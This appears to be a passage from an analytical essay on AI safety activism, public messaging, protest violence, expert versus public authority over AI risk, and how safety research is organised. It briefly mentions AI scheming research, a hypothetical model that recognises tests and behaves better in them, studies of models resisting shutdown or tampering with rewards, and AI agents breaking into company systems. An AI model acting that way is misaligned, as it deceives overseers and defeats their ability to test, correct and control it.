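But so far campaigners have changed their demands without much trouble. Between 2023 and 2025 they moved from calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 to calling for a ban on superintelligence. At a rally in Berlin in November 2026, they called on Germany to start negotiating an international agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). The later demands contain no technical limit, so they should go out of date more slowly. They are also too vague to enforce, and specialists would have to turn them into law.

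Leicht also fears that other causes could take over the movement. Few people join a protest because of an argument about losing control of AI, so organisers have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big companies, which are easier to explain. Politicians who want to please the movement may then pass a popular law that does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Two protests in late 2026 show what he has in mind. On 5 December hundreds of people marched through London behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, but doesn't mention extinction. Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion organised the march,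 so it is not really a case of a safety campaign that moved on to other issues, but it does show how easily those issues can draw people to a protest.

The American walkout of 20 October is a better test, because people worried about extinction took part, though it was one of many causes in the coalition. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, alongside a nurses' union, the Women's March and several environmental organisations. It also quotes someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the protesters who gathered at OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

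Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks such alliances are necessary. He told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, says the field must "take side roads to get to the destination". But Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm the experts, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

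A movement that began with extinction risk and came to oppose AI in general could also hold back more of AI's near-term benefits than one that kept to its original aim. Unlike a pause on new frontier models, a ban on new data centres could make computing power scarcer for everyone, including hospitals that only want to use AI to read scans.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners have a strong reason to let their message drift away from existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (November 2025), tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. It aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages were the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, then children, then weapons of mass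 destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, since all three did well. Jobs came first, but may be less useful to campaigners than that ranking suggests. People in focus groups cared a great deal about work, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action.

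Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The first explanation is shaky. Twenty-one laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tried to replicate a classic experiment in which thinking about death made people defend their own culture more strongly, and they found no such effect.

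The ranking is useful, but Trippenbach and colleagues infer too much from it when they say that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. One theme had to come last, even if all six could persuade many people to sign a petition. The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't require them to sign anything. Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled the mental health theme down from roughly the middle of the ranking, and better wording might similarly have moved extinction up. Most of the team work for organisations that want to raise public concern about AI, including the Seismic Foundation. This may make them keener to find a message that works, but it gives them no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

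Search data fit the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, frightening headlines changed beliefs a little. People can evidently come to think extinction more likely and still care more about the risks chatbots pose to their children.

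The test and the searches don't establish whom to warn. Talking about jobs and children is the better way to build public pressure for AI laws of any kind, but someone who wants a law against superintelligence in particular may prefer a smaller group of supporters who understand what they are asking for.

### Manufactured support

Leicht also worries that organised campaigns will discredit public support that already exists. His main example is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives had passed the provision in May as part of a budget bill. Leicht thinks senators removed it because they believed the opposition was genuine. Its best-known voices were Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety groups had spent the previous year recruiting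 conservative voters, the provision's supporters could have called the opposition astroturf, meaning a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one.

The vote is weaker evidence of popular feeling than the margin suggests, partly because even the moratorium's leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it, mostly to keep their own powers. Blackburn spoke for children and for Nashville's musicians, who fear AI copies of their voices. Little of the opposition had to do with extinction. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht explains in a footnote that its role was too small compared with Bannon's for anyone to use it against the other opponents.

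Later events allow a rough test of his prediction. By December 2025 campaigners had published a bestselling book, held hunger strikes and collected signatures against superintelligence. When Republican leaders then tried to put a similar moratorium into a defence bill, they had to give up again. Public opposition evidently still influenced Congress, though Trump responded by ordering federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

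Opponents will probably allege astroturfing whatever campaigners do. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI's risks as propaganda paid for with "dark money", according to Transformer. Leicht himself reports that senior officials were tracing which policy organisations took money from safety funders before any mass movement existed. Specialists can also damage their field without protesters being involved. Leicht writes that AI safety suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to it, turned out to have committed fraud.

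Leicht also expects extreme protesters to damage the standing of moderate experts. The experimental evidence on militant groups, which social scientists call a movement's radical flank, is mostly against him. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants judged a moderate group after reading about another group in the same movement. If the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderates rose because they seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

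Something similar may have happened in Britain, where Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks and the group admitted it had failed, but researchers at Social Change Lab told Transformer that the group had made home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Social Change Lab favours protest movements, however, and other factors may also have helped, including the rise in energy prices soon afterwards.

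Leicht accepts this research but says it applies only where the public can tell moderates from radicals. He doubts that people can do so in AI, where moderates and radicals may share funders. Some organisations have worked hard to distance themselves from radicals. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut AI down.

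### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters the same day. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he had tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene and a document that called for the murder of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Nobody was hurt. State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7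 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

This is the hardest case for people who want to warn the public. The suspect had written online about the risk of extinction and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that killing them is the lesser evil. Even if the belief were true, the reasoning would be bad, because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and carry on, and the movement would lose public sympathy, but a person in a psychotic state is unlikely to be persuaded by that.

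Other threats that year had different motives. Two people arrested for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing had no reported connection to the first suspect. In Indianapolis, someone reportedly shot at a councillor's home after a vote on a data centre and left a note that read "No Data Centers". HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* mentions both the Indianapolis shooting and the San Francisco attack, and cautions that they don't prove a unified movement exists. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that in April a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children over something he said the company had stolen.

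Much of this anger would remain if nobody mentioned extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article on AI and terrorism, argues that AI is disrupting work and institutions in ways that have preceded political violence. Companies' publicity may add to the danger. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that presenting AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

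It is unclear whether organised politics makes such attacks more or less likely. Transformer argues that it gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning haven't led to the expected violence against oil executives. That is true of killings, but some environmental campaigners were destructive. In 2002 the FBI blamed the Earth Liberation Front and its animal-rights counterpart for more than 600 crimes and $43 million of damage over six years. On the other hand, Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he hated modern technology, lived alone and belonged to no movement.

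International comparisons offer indirect support for the idea that politics can give people an alternative to violence. Quan Li (2005) studied about 119 countries and found fewer international terrorist attacks where more people took part in democratic politics. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports researchers' warning that spying on peaceful protesters or silencing reasonable calls for regulation could push more people towards violence.

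An organised group can also notice a dangerous member. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist from the group Stop AI. Stop AI said it had already expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Someone who reads frightening articles alone has no group to notice the danger and report it. But the man accused of the attack in April had also been posting in a public chat group, so membership alone is a weak safeguard.

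### What the campaigns had achieved by late 2026

Protests against superintelligence have grown but are still small. In 2025 a handful of people went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In March 2026 he organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. About 90 people came to the rally in Berlin that November. PauseAI's largest march in London took place three weeks later. Mills puts attendance at about 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's Albanian-language report, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, puts it in the hundreds. By comparison, up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

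The campaigns have had more success with politicians than with crowds. In August 2025, PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on safety testing. By that December, ControlAI, which briefs legislators one at a time, had more than 100 parliamentarians backing its call for binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI in February 2026 to meet Yudkowsky and Soares. This is closer to lobbying than to a mass movement, though public campaigns may have made politicians more willing to listen.

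No government had agreed to a pause by early December 2026. Congress was considering three bills on frontier models, but it is hard to credit the protesters with them. AI agents had broken into companies' systems that summer, which gave legislators a much stronger reason to act. The protesters may have helped by having a demand ready when that happened.

People who worked quietly with governments can point to bigger results. Transformer credits them with safety provisions in Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, and with Britain's institute for testing models. But Trump cancelled the order within hours of taking office, and few voters would have known enough about it to complain. Rules that only specialists understand may be easier to introduce, but a later government may also face less opposition when it repeals them.

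Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support against a powerful industry. The campaign formed its founding committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade 20 years later, and took about three more decades to end slavery itself. PauseAI began in 2023, so at the same pace it would win its first major law in 2043.

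## Whether specialists should decide how AI risk is handled

Judging how likely an AI model is to fail is different from choosing how much risk other people must bear. People who want to leave AI safety to specialists often assume that those who understand the danger best should also decide how dangerous a model can be before a government blocks it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines a reply to any expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon knows better than the patient how often an operation goes wrong, but still needs the patient's consent.

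### A model that could cure or kill

Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose model that is very good at biology. The medical benefits are plausible. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Claude has designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many medicines do, a task that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Say the new model would speed up research enough to save 50,000 lives, but might also help someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Specialists put the chance of that at 1 in 10,000, though some say it is ten times higher and others ten times lower.

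The company could also release the model only to laboratories it has vetted. Assume this keeps 80% of the medical benefit and removes 90% of the risk. The table shows the average number of lives saved, minus the expected deaths from a pandemic.

| Chance of a pandemic with general release | General release | Vetted laboratories only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 49,000 | 39,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 39,000 |
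| 1 in 1,000 | −50,000 | 30,000 |

We need specialists to test the model and narrow the range of estimates. Few other people would know whether vetting laboratories removes 90% of the risk or 10%. But testing cannot settle which estimate to act on while the estimates still differ, or whether saving 50,000 patients justifies even a tiny chance of killing 100 million people. Some of the people at risk would also get none of the benefit. A farmer in Malawi who will never be able to afford the new drugs would face the same pandemic as a cancer patient in Boston.

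In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Of these, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 44% put "prioritizing safety over growth" among their top three ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity. Many people evidently want both, but the survey didn't measure how much of one they would give up for the other. When asked whom they would trust to make decisions about AI, respondents most often chose independent experts (43%), compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies.

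Britain has given the public a say in a similar decision about nuclear power. Frank Layfield, who led the long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could comment. In 1988 the regulator proposed that no member of the public should face more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year from a large industrial plant. Engineers calculate whether a plant meets the limit but don't choose it alone, whereas AI companies still largely set their own limits.

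The division is never perfectly clean. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester who declares a model safe after 100 trials instead of 10,000 has already made part of the decision about risk.

### What specialists know

The best argument for specialists is that laws written without them can fail for technical reasons. California's threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes most of the recent Claude models, and few voters could say what should replace it.

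*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that officials have quietly handled asteroids and biological weapons better than almost any other risk, and that voters also had little influence on most early American AI policy, such as limits on chip exports. The record on asteroids is mixed. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which was a success for specialists. But in 2005 Congress had told the agency to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and by then it had found fewer than half. More public pressure might have brought more money for the search. Asteroids are also politically easier than AI, because deflecting one doesn't require giving up benefits such as new cancer drugs.

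Biological weapons are a poor example of a risk that officials handled well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a vast weapons programme staffed by specialists. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Secrecy made it easier for the government to break the treaty and lie about the deaths.

Forecasts are a fairer test of what AI specialists know. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated AI's progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In December 2024, for example, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics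 until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

A government that had listened to AI experts would therefore have been less surprised than one that followed public opinion, though it would still have prepared too late. But the heads of AI companies also made good forecasts, which Todd found only slightly too optimistic. If accurate forecasts gave people the right to decide, those executives would have a strong claim to set the limits on their own products, which hardly anyone who wants independent experts in charge would accept.

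Knowing how fast AI will improve is also different from knowing how likely it is to kill people. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about the Cold War, and wondered what the word "expert" meant. Forecasts of AI risk raise the same question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters' record on AI progress is a reason to doubt their lower figure, but it doesn't show that 3% is right.

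### The gap between insiders and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey reached 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

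If the staff are right, most voters would be choosing limits for a technology much weaker than the one they are about to get. Todd's results make that more plausible. However, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and its employees have a financial interest in believing the product will succeed.

Among both insiders and outsiders, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how those capabilities would affect jobs. This is a reason to explain the evidence to the public before asking for a decision. The comparison was about jobs, so it doesn't show that insiders and outsiders would accept the same risk of catastrophe.

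### Who defines safety

In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts should decide alone what counts as safe AI, least of all technologists. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes their alternative as "sociotechnical", meaning that it looks at an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For instance, an engineer who tests only a program that reads scans would miss the harm it might do to patients if the hospital dismisses the radiologists who used to catch its mistakes.

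Eliezer Yudkowsky opposes widening the definition of AI safety. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), he says that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Albergotti agrees, and imagines the confusion if America's workplace safety agency also had to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always covered a broad range of harms, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one narrowing it.

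Yudkowsky is right that the two projects need different skills. A person who can detect bias in loan decisions may know nothing about pathogens. But naming the projects separately doesn't settle how much money each should get, and specialists in either field will tend to think their own deserves more. Elected politicians have also used the broader definition. Chen (2023) recounts in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that Vice President Kamala Harris, during the Bletchley summit, spoke of threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals and vulnerable groups. She was setting priorities, which is a politician's job, and no experiment could have proved her definition wrong.

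### A small field

Specialists' agreement is most convincing when they have reached it independently. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) doubt that people in AI safety reached theirs this way. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the study of existential risk. Its members sustain it through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career on the group's advice, and later publish research on the forums where the group found its ideas. Large grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped the community expand in 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange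 went bankrupt.

None of this shows that its members are wrong about AI. Cardiologists also train together, share funders and read the same journals. But if 20 researchers learned to worry from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people who came to the question separately. Warnings from outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton, who became famous for his work on neural networks, don't have this weakness.

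Some safety experts share the concern. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 prominent safety experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, about big mistakes their community had made. According to Transformer, the most common complaints were that the community relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders would find it hard to trust people whose stated motives tended to lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, asked what we would think if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. These criticisms deserve some weight because experts have little to gain from calling their own community insular. However, 17 people can't represent the field, and the interviewer changed the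 questions along the way.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closely connected the field is. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities and are friends or partners. The article quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' signs. The comparison is a good reason to have outsiders check the scheming experiments, but not to ignore them, and the researchers who wrote the paper take the danger seriously.

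### When companies employ the specialists

Jecker and colleagues' complaint about executives who lead debates on AI ethics also applies to safety researchers on a company's payroll. Unlike most outsiders, these researchers can study the newest models, but their employer decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers closely for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Another former researcher said claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its drawbacks. Both were speaking about one company. The problem they describe is more serious than dishonest results, because outsiders can't notice research that never began.

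In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety directed this suspicion at Anthropic, the company best known for its caution. It organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

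The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which shows how hard it is to find a specialist with no ties to AI companies. Anthropic's abandoned commitment is stronger evidence than the number of signatures. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. But its own experts had helped write a limit meant to protect everyone, and the company could remove it without asking anyone outside.

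Distrust of the companies is also widespread among young people. More than three in four young Americans don't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrust Sam Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). An opinion article in Common Dreams objects that AI companies could reorganise work and political power without people's consent, an objection that would apply even to a company everyone trusted.

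Medicine has a partial solution. Drug companies employ excellent scientists and pay for most trials of new drugs, but a regulator decides whether a drug can be sold, and its reviewers generally may not own shares in the companies they regulate. AI developers could likewise supply the evidence without making the final decision.

### The recombinant DNA debate

The best-known case of scientists restricting their own work began in the early 1970s, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to move genes between organisms, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do similar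 work.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers seem to have complied, although no law required it. The following February about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work after the seven-month pause, with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules for its grant holders.

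Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

The public got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded hearings in June and July 1976, and the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, which it later extended. The council also appointed a review board of eight residents not involved in the research, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. They questioned scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 unanimously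 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with extra safeguards, such as a city biohazards committee. The council enacted these recommendations the next month.

Evidence suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and hardly any became infected. The NIH relaxed its rules from the end of 1978 and eventually let most routine experiments go ahead without prior approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine made this way. Human growth hormone followed in 1985, replacing a version taken from dead bodies that had given some children a fatal brain disease. A hepatitis B vaccine was approved in 1986.

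The rules did hold some work back. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech, a small company, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules didn't restrict. Patients probably lost little, since Genentech succeeded that same year and most diabetics could already use insulin from pigs and cattle. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm a mistake, but by then experiments had shown that the danger was small.

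Supporters of specialist control can point out that scientists noticed the danger before any politician did, paused promptly and loosened the rules when the evidence changed. The best counterargument is that Cambridge residents with no training in molecular biology reached a decision close to the experts' own and didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, moved into Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the world's largest clusters of biotechnology firms. But the board depended on scientists to explain the risks, and it was lucky that the scientists disagreed in public.

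Neither side can apply the case to AI without adjustments. In 1974 most of the researchers worked at universities on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw funding. AI companies would lose billions of dollars by stopping, and no grant agency can discipline them. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists and the public should agree on rules early, because once company scientists dominated the research it would be too late.

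### Citizens advised by experts

Since then, governments and companies have tried more deliberate ways to combine the two kinds of judgment. In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers choose ordinary people to reflect the wider population, let them question experts over several days, and ask them for recommendations.

The clearest results come from two British juries in 2019, each of 18 people who met for five days. They considered what to do when a more accurate AI system is harder to explain. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that jurors preferred accuracy when the AI diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight when it screened job applicants or dealt with offenders. Specialists had often assumed that people would want an explanation in every setting. The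 data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine shows that giving the public a say doesn't have to make AI less useful.

Other exercises have had less influence. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public, whose recommendations included a global body of citizens, impartial experts and governments to oversee AI. No government had promised to act on their advice. In 2024 Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends, but by then the European Union had settled the terms of its AI Act.

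In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. A model trained on their principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to those it used for Claude 3. Participants could influence the product but not overrule the company, which had kept the power to choose which suggestions to adopt.

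None of these groups had to set an acceptable chance of disaster, and a jury might find that much harder than choosing between accuracy and explanation. Time is another obstacle, because the Cambridge board took about four months to decide on one kind of laboratory, and an AI company may release a new model sooner than that. A jury on frontier AI would probably have to set a limit in advance, as Britain's regulator did for industrial plants, and leave specialists to test each model against it.

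## Whether safety should be a separate research field or part of all AI development

Some people think keeping AI within acceptable limits on risk takes a separate research field with its own teams and money, while others would make it part of the job of everyone who builds AI. The second approach would remove much of the supposed competition between safety and AI's benefits, because the same people would be responsible for making a cancer detector work and making it safe.

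### One product, two arrangements

Suppose a company uses another company's general-purpose model to build an assistant that reads patients' messages to a clinic and flags those that need a reply the same day. The developers could hand the finished assistant to a safety team that reports to the chief executive, tests it for a month and can stop the launch. Or the company could have no such team and give every developer safety duties. The person who collects the training data would then check it for gaps, and the person who designs the screen would watch nurses use it.

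| Fault | Separate safety team | Duties for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| The training data treat a message as urgent only if the patient later went to hospital, so the assistant underrates people who live far from one | May miss it if the test data have the same gap | The person who collected the data is well placed to notice |
| Nurses stop reading messages that the assistant hasn't flagged | Misses it if the team tests only the software | The designer may see it while watching nurses work |
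| A manager makes the assistant flag fewer messages just before launch, because a customer complained about false alarms | Can refuse to approve the launch | Developers may object, but they have a deadline and answer to that manager |
| The underlying model recognises tests and behaves better in them than in the clinic | Can look for it, given the right experts | Nobody is likely to look |

Either arrangement can also make people less careful. Developers who know that a safety team will test their work may check it less thoroughly, and where everyone is responsible, each person may assume that a colleague has checked. US rules for medical devices long combined both arrangements. From the 1990s, a manufacturer's design reviews had to include people from every department concerned, plus someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review.

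### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI with bridges to argue that safety should be part of all AI development. Civil engineering has no separate branch for bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what makes something a bridge. Russell wants AI researchers to think about safety in the same way, and to count a system that harms its users as bad AI.

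Russell is right about the aim, but bridge builders do use separate checkers. In 1970 two steel bridges collapsed during construction, one in Wales and one in Australia, and killed 39 people. A British inquiry then recommended independent checks on such designs, and a separate organisation still has to check the most complex bridges in Britain. Engineers also understand bridge failures far better than anyone understands why a large AI model misbehaves. Russell founded a specialised centre at Berkeley in 2016, as Transformer recounts, though the centre's stated mission is to reorient AI research as a whole.

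Much safety research already resembles ordinary engineering. In a 2025 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. They had searched for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept only those that stated a clear need for safe AI. Noisy data and outliers were the most common risk, followed by a lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody can understand, and systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines that tamper with their own rewards, and included the papers directly about existential risk.

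The search words partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common term in machine learning, including in papers on classifying blurry pictures, so a search for it was bound to find many of those. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out papers that applied only to one narrow use. A study of how to make one cancer detector work with a new scanner wouldn't have counted, so the review may understate how much work goes into making particular medical products reliable.

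Research that makes AI more reliable serves both safety and near-term benefits. A program that fails on grainy images is no use to a hospital with old scanners, so research that makes it work on those images makes it both safer and more useful there. Moving money from this research to projects aimed directly at near-term benefits might reduce those benefits.

But critics of spending on existential risk object to other research, such as studies of whether a model would resist being switched off, which do little for patients this year. "Safety research" includes both these studies and the work on grainy images, so its total size is a poor guide to how much it might be reducing AI's benefits.

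### How much research is about safety

Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend heavily on how safety is defined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the latest study, used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, three of them about AI ethics, and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

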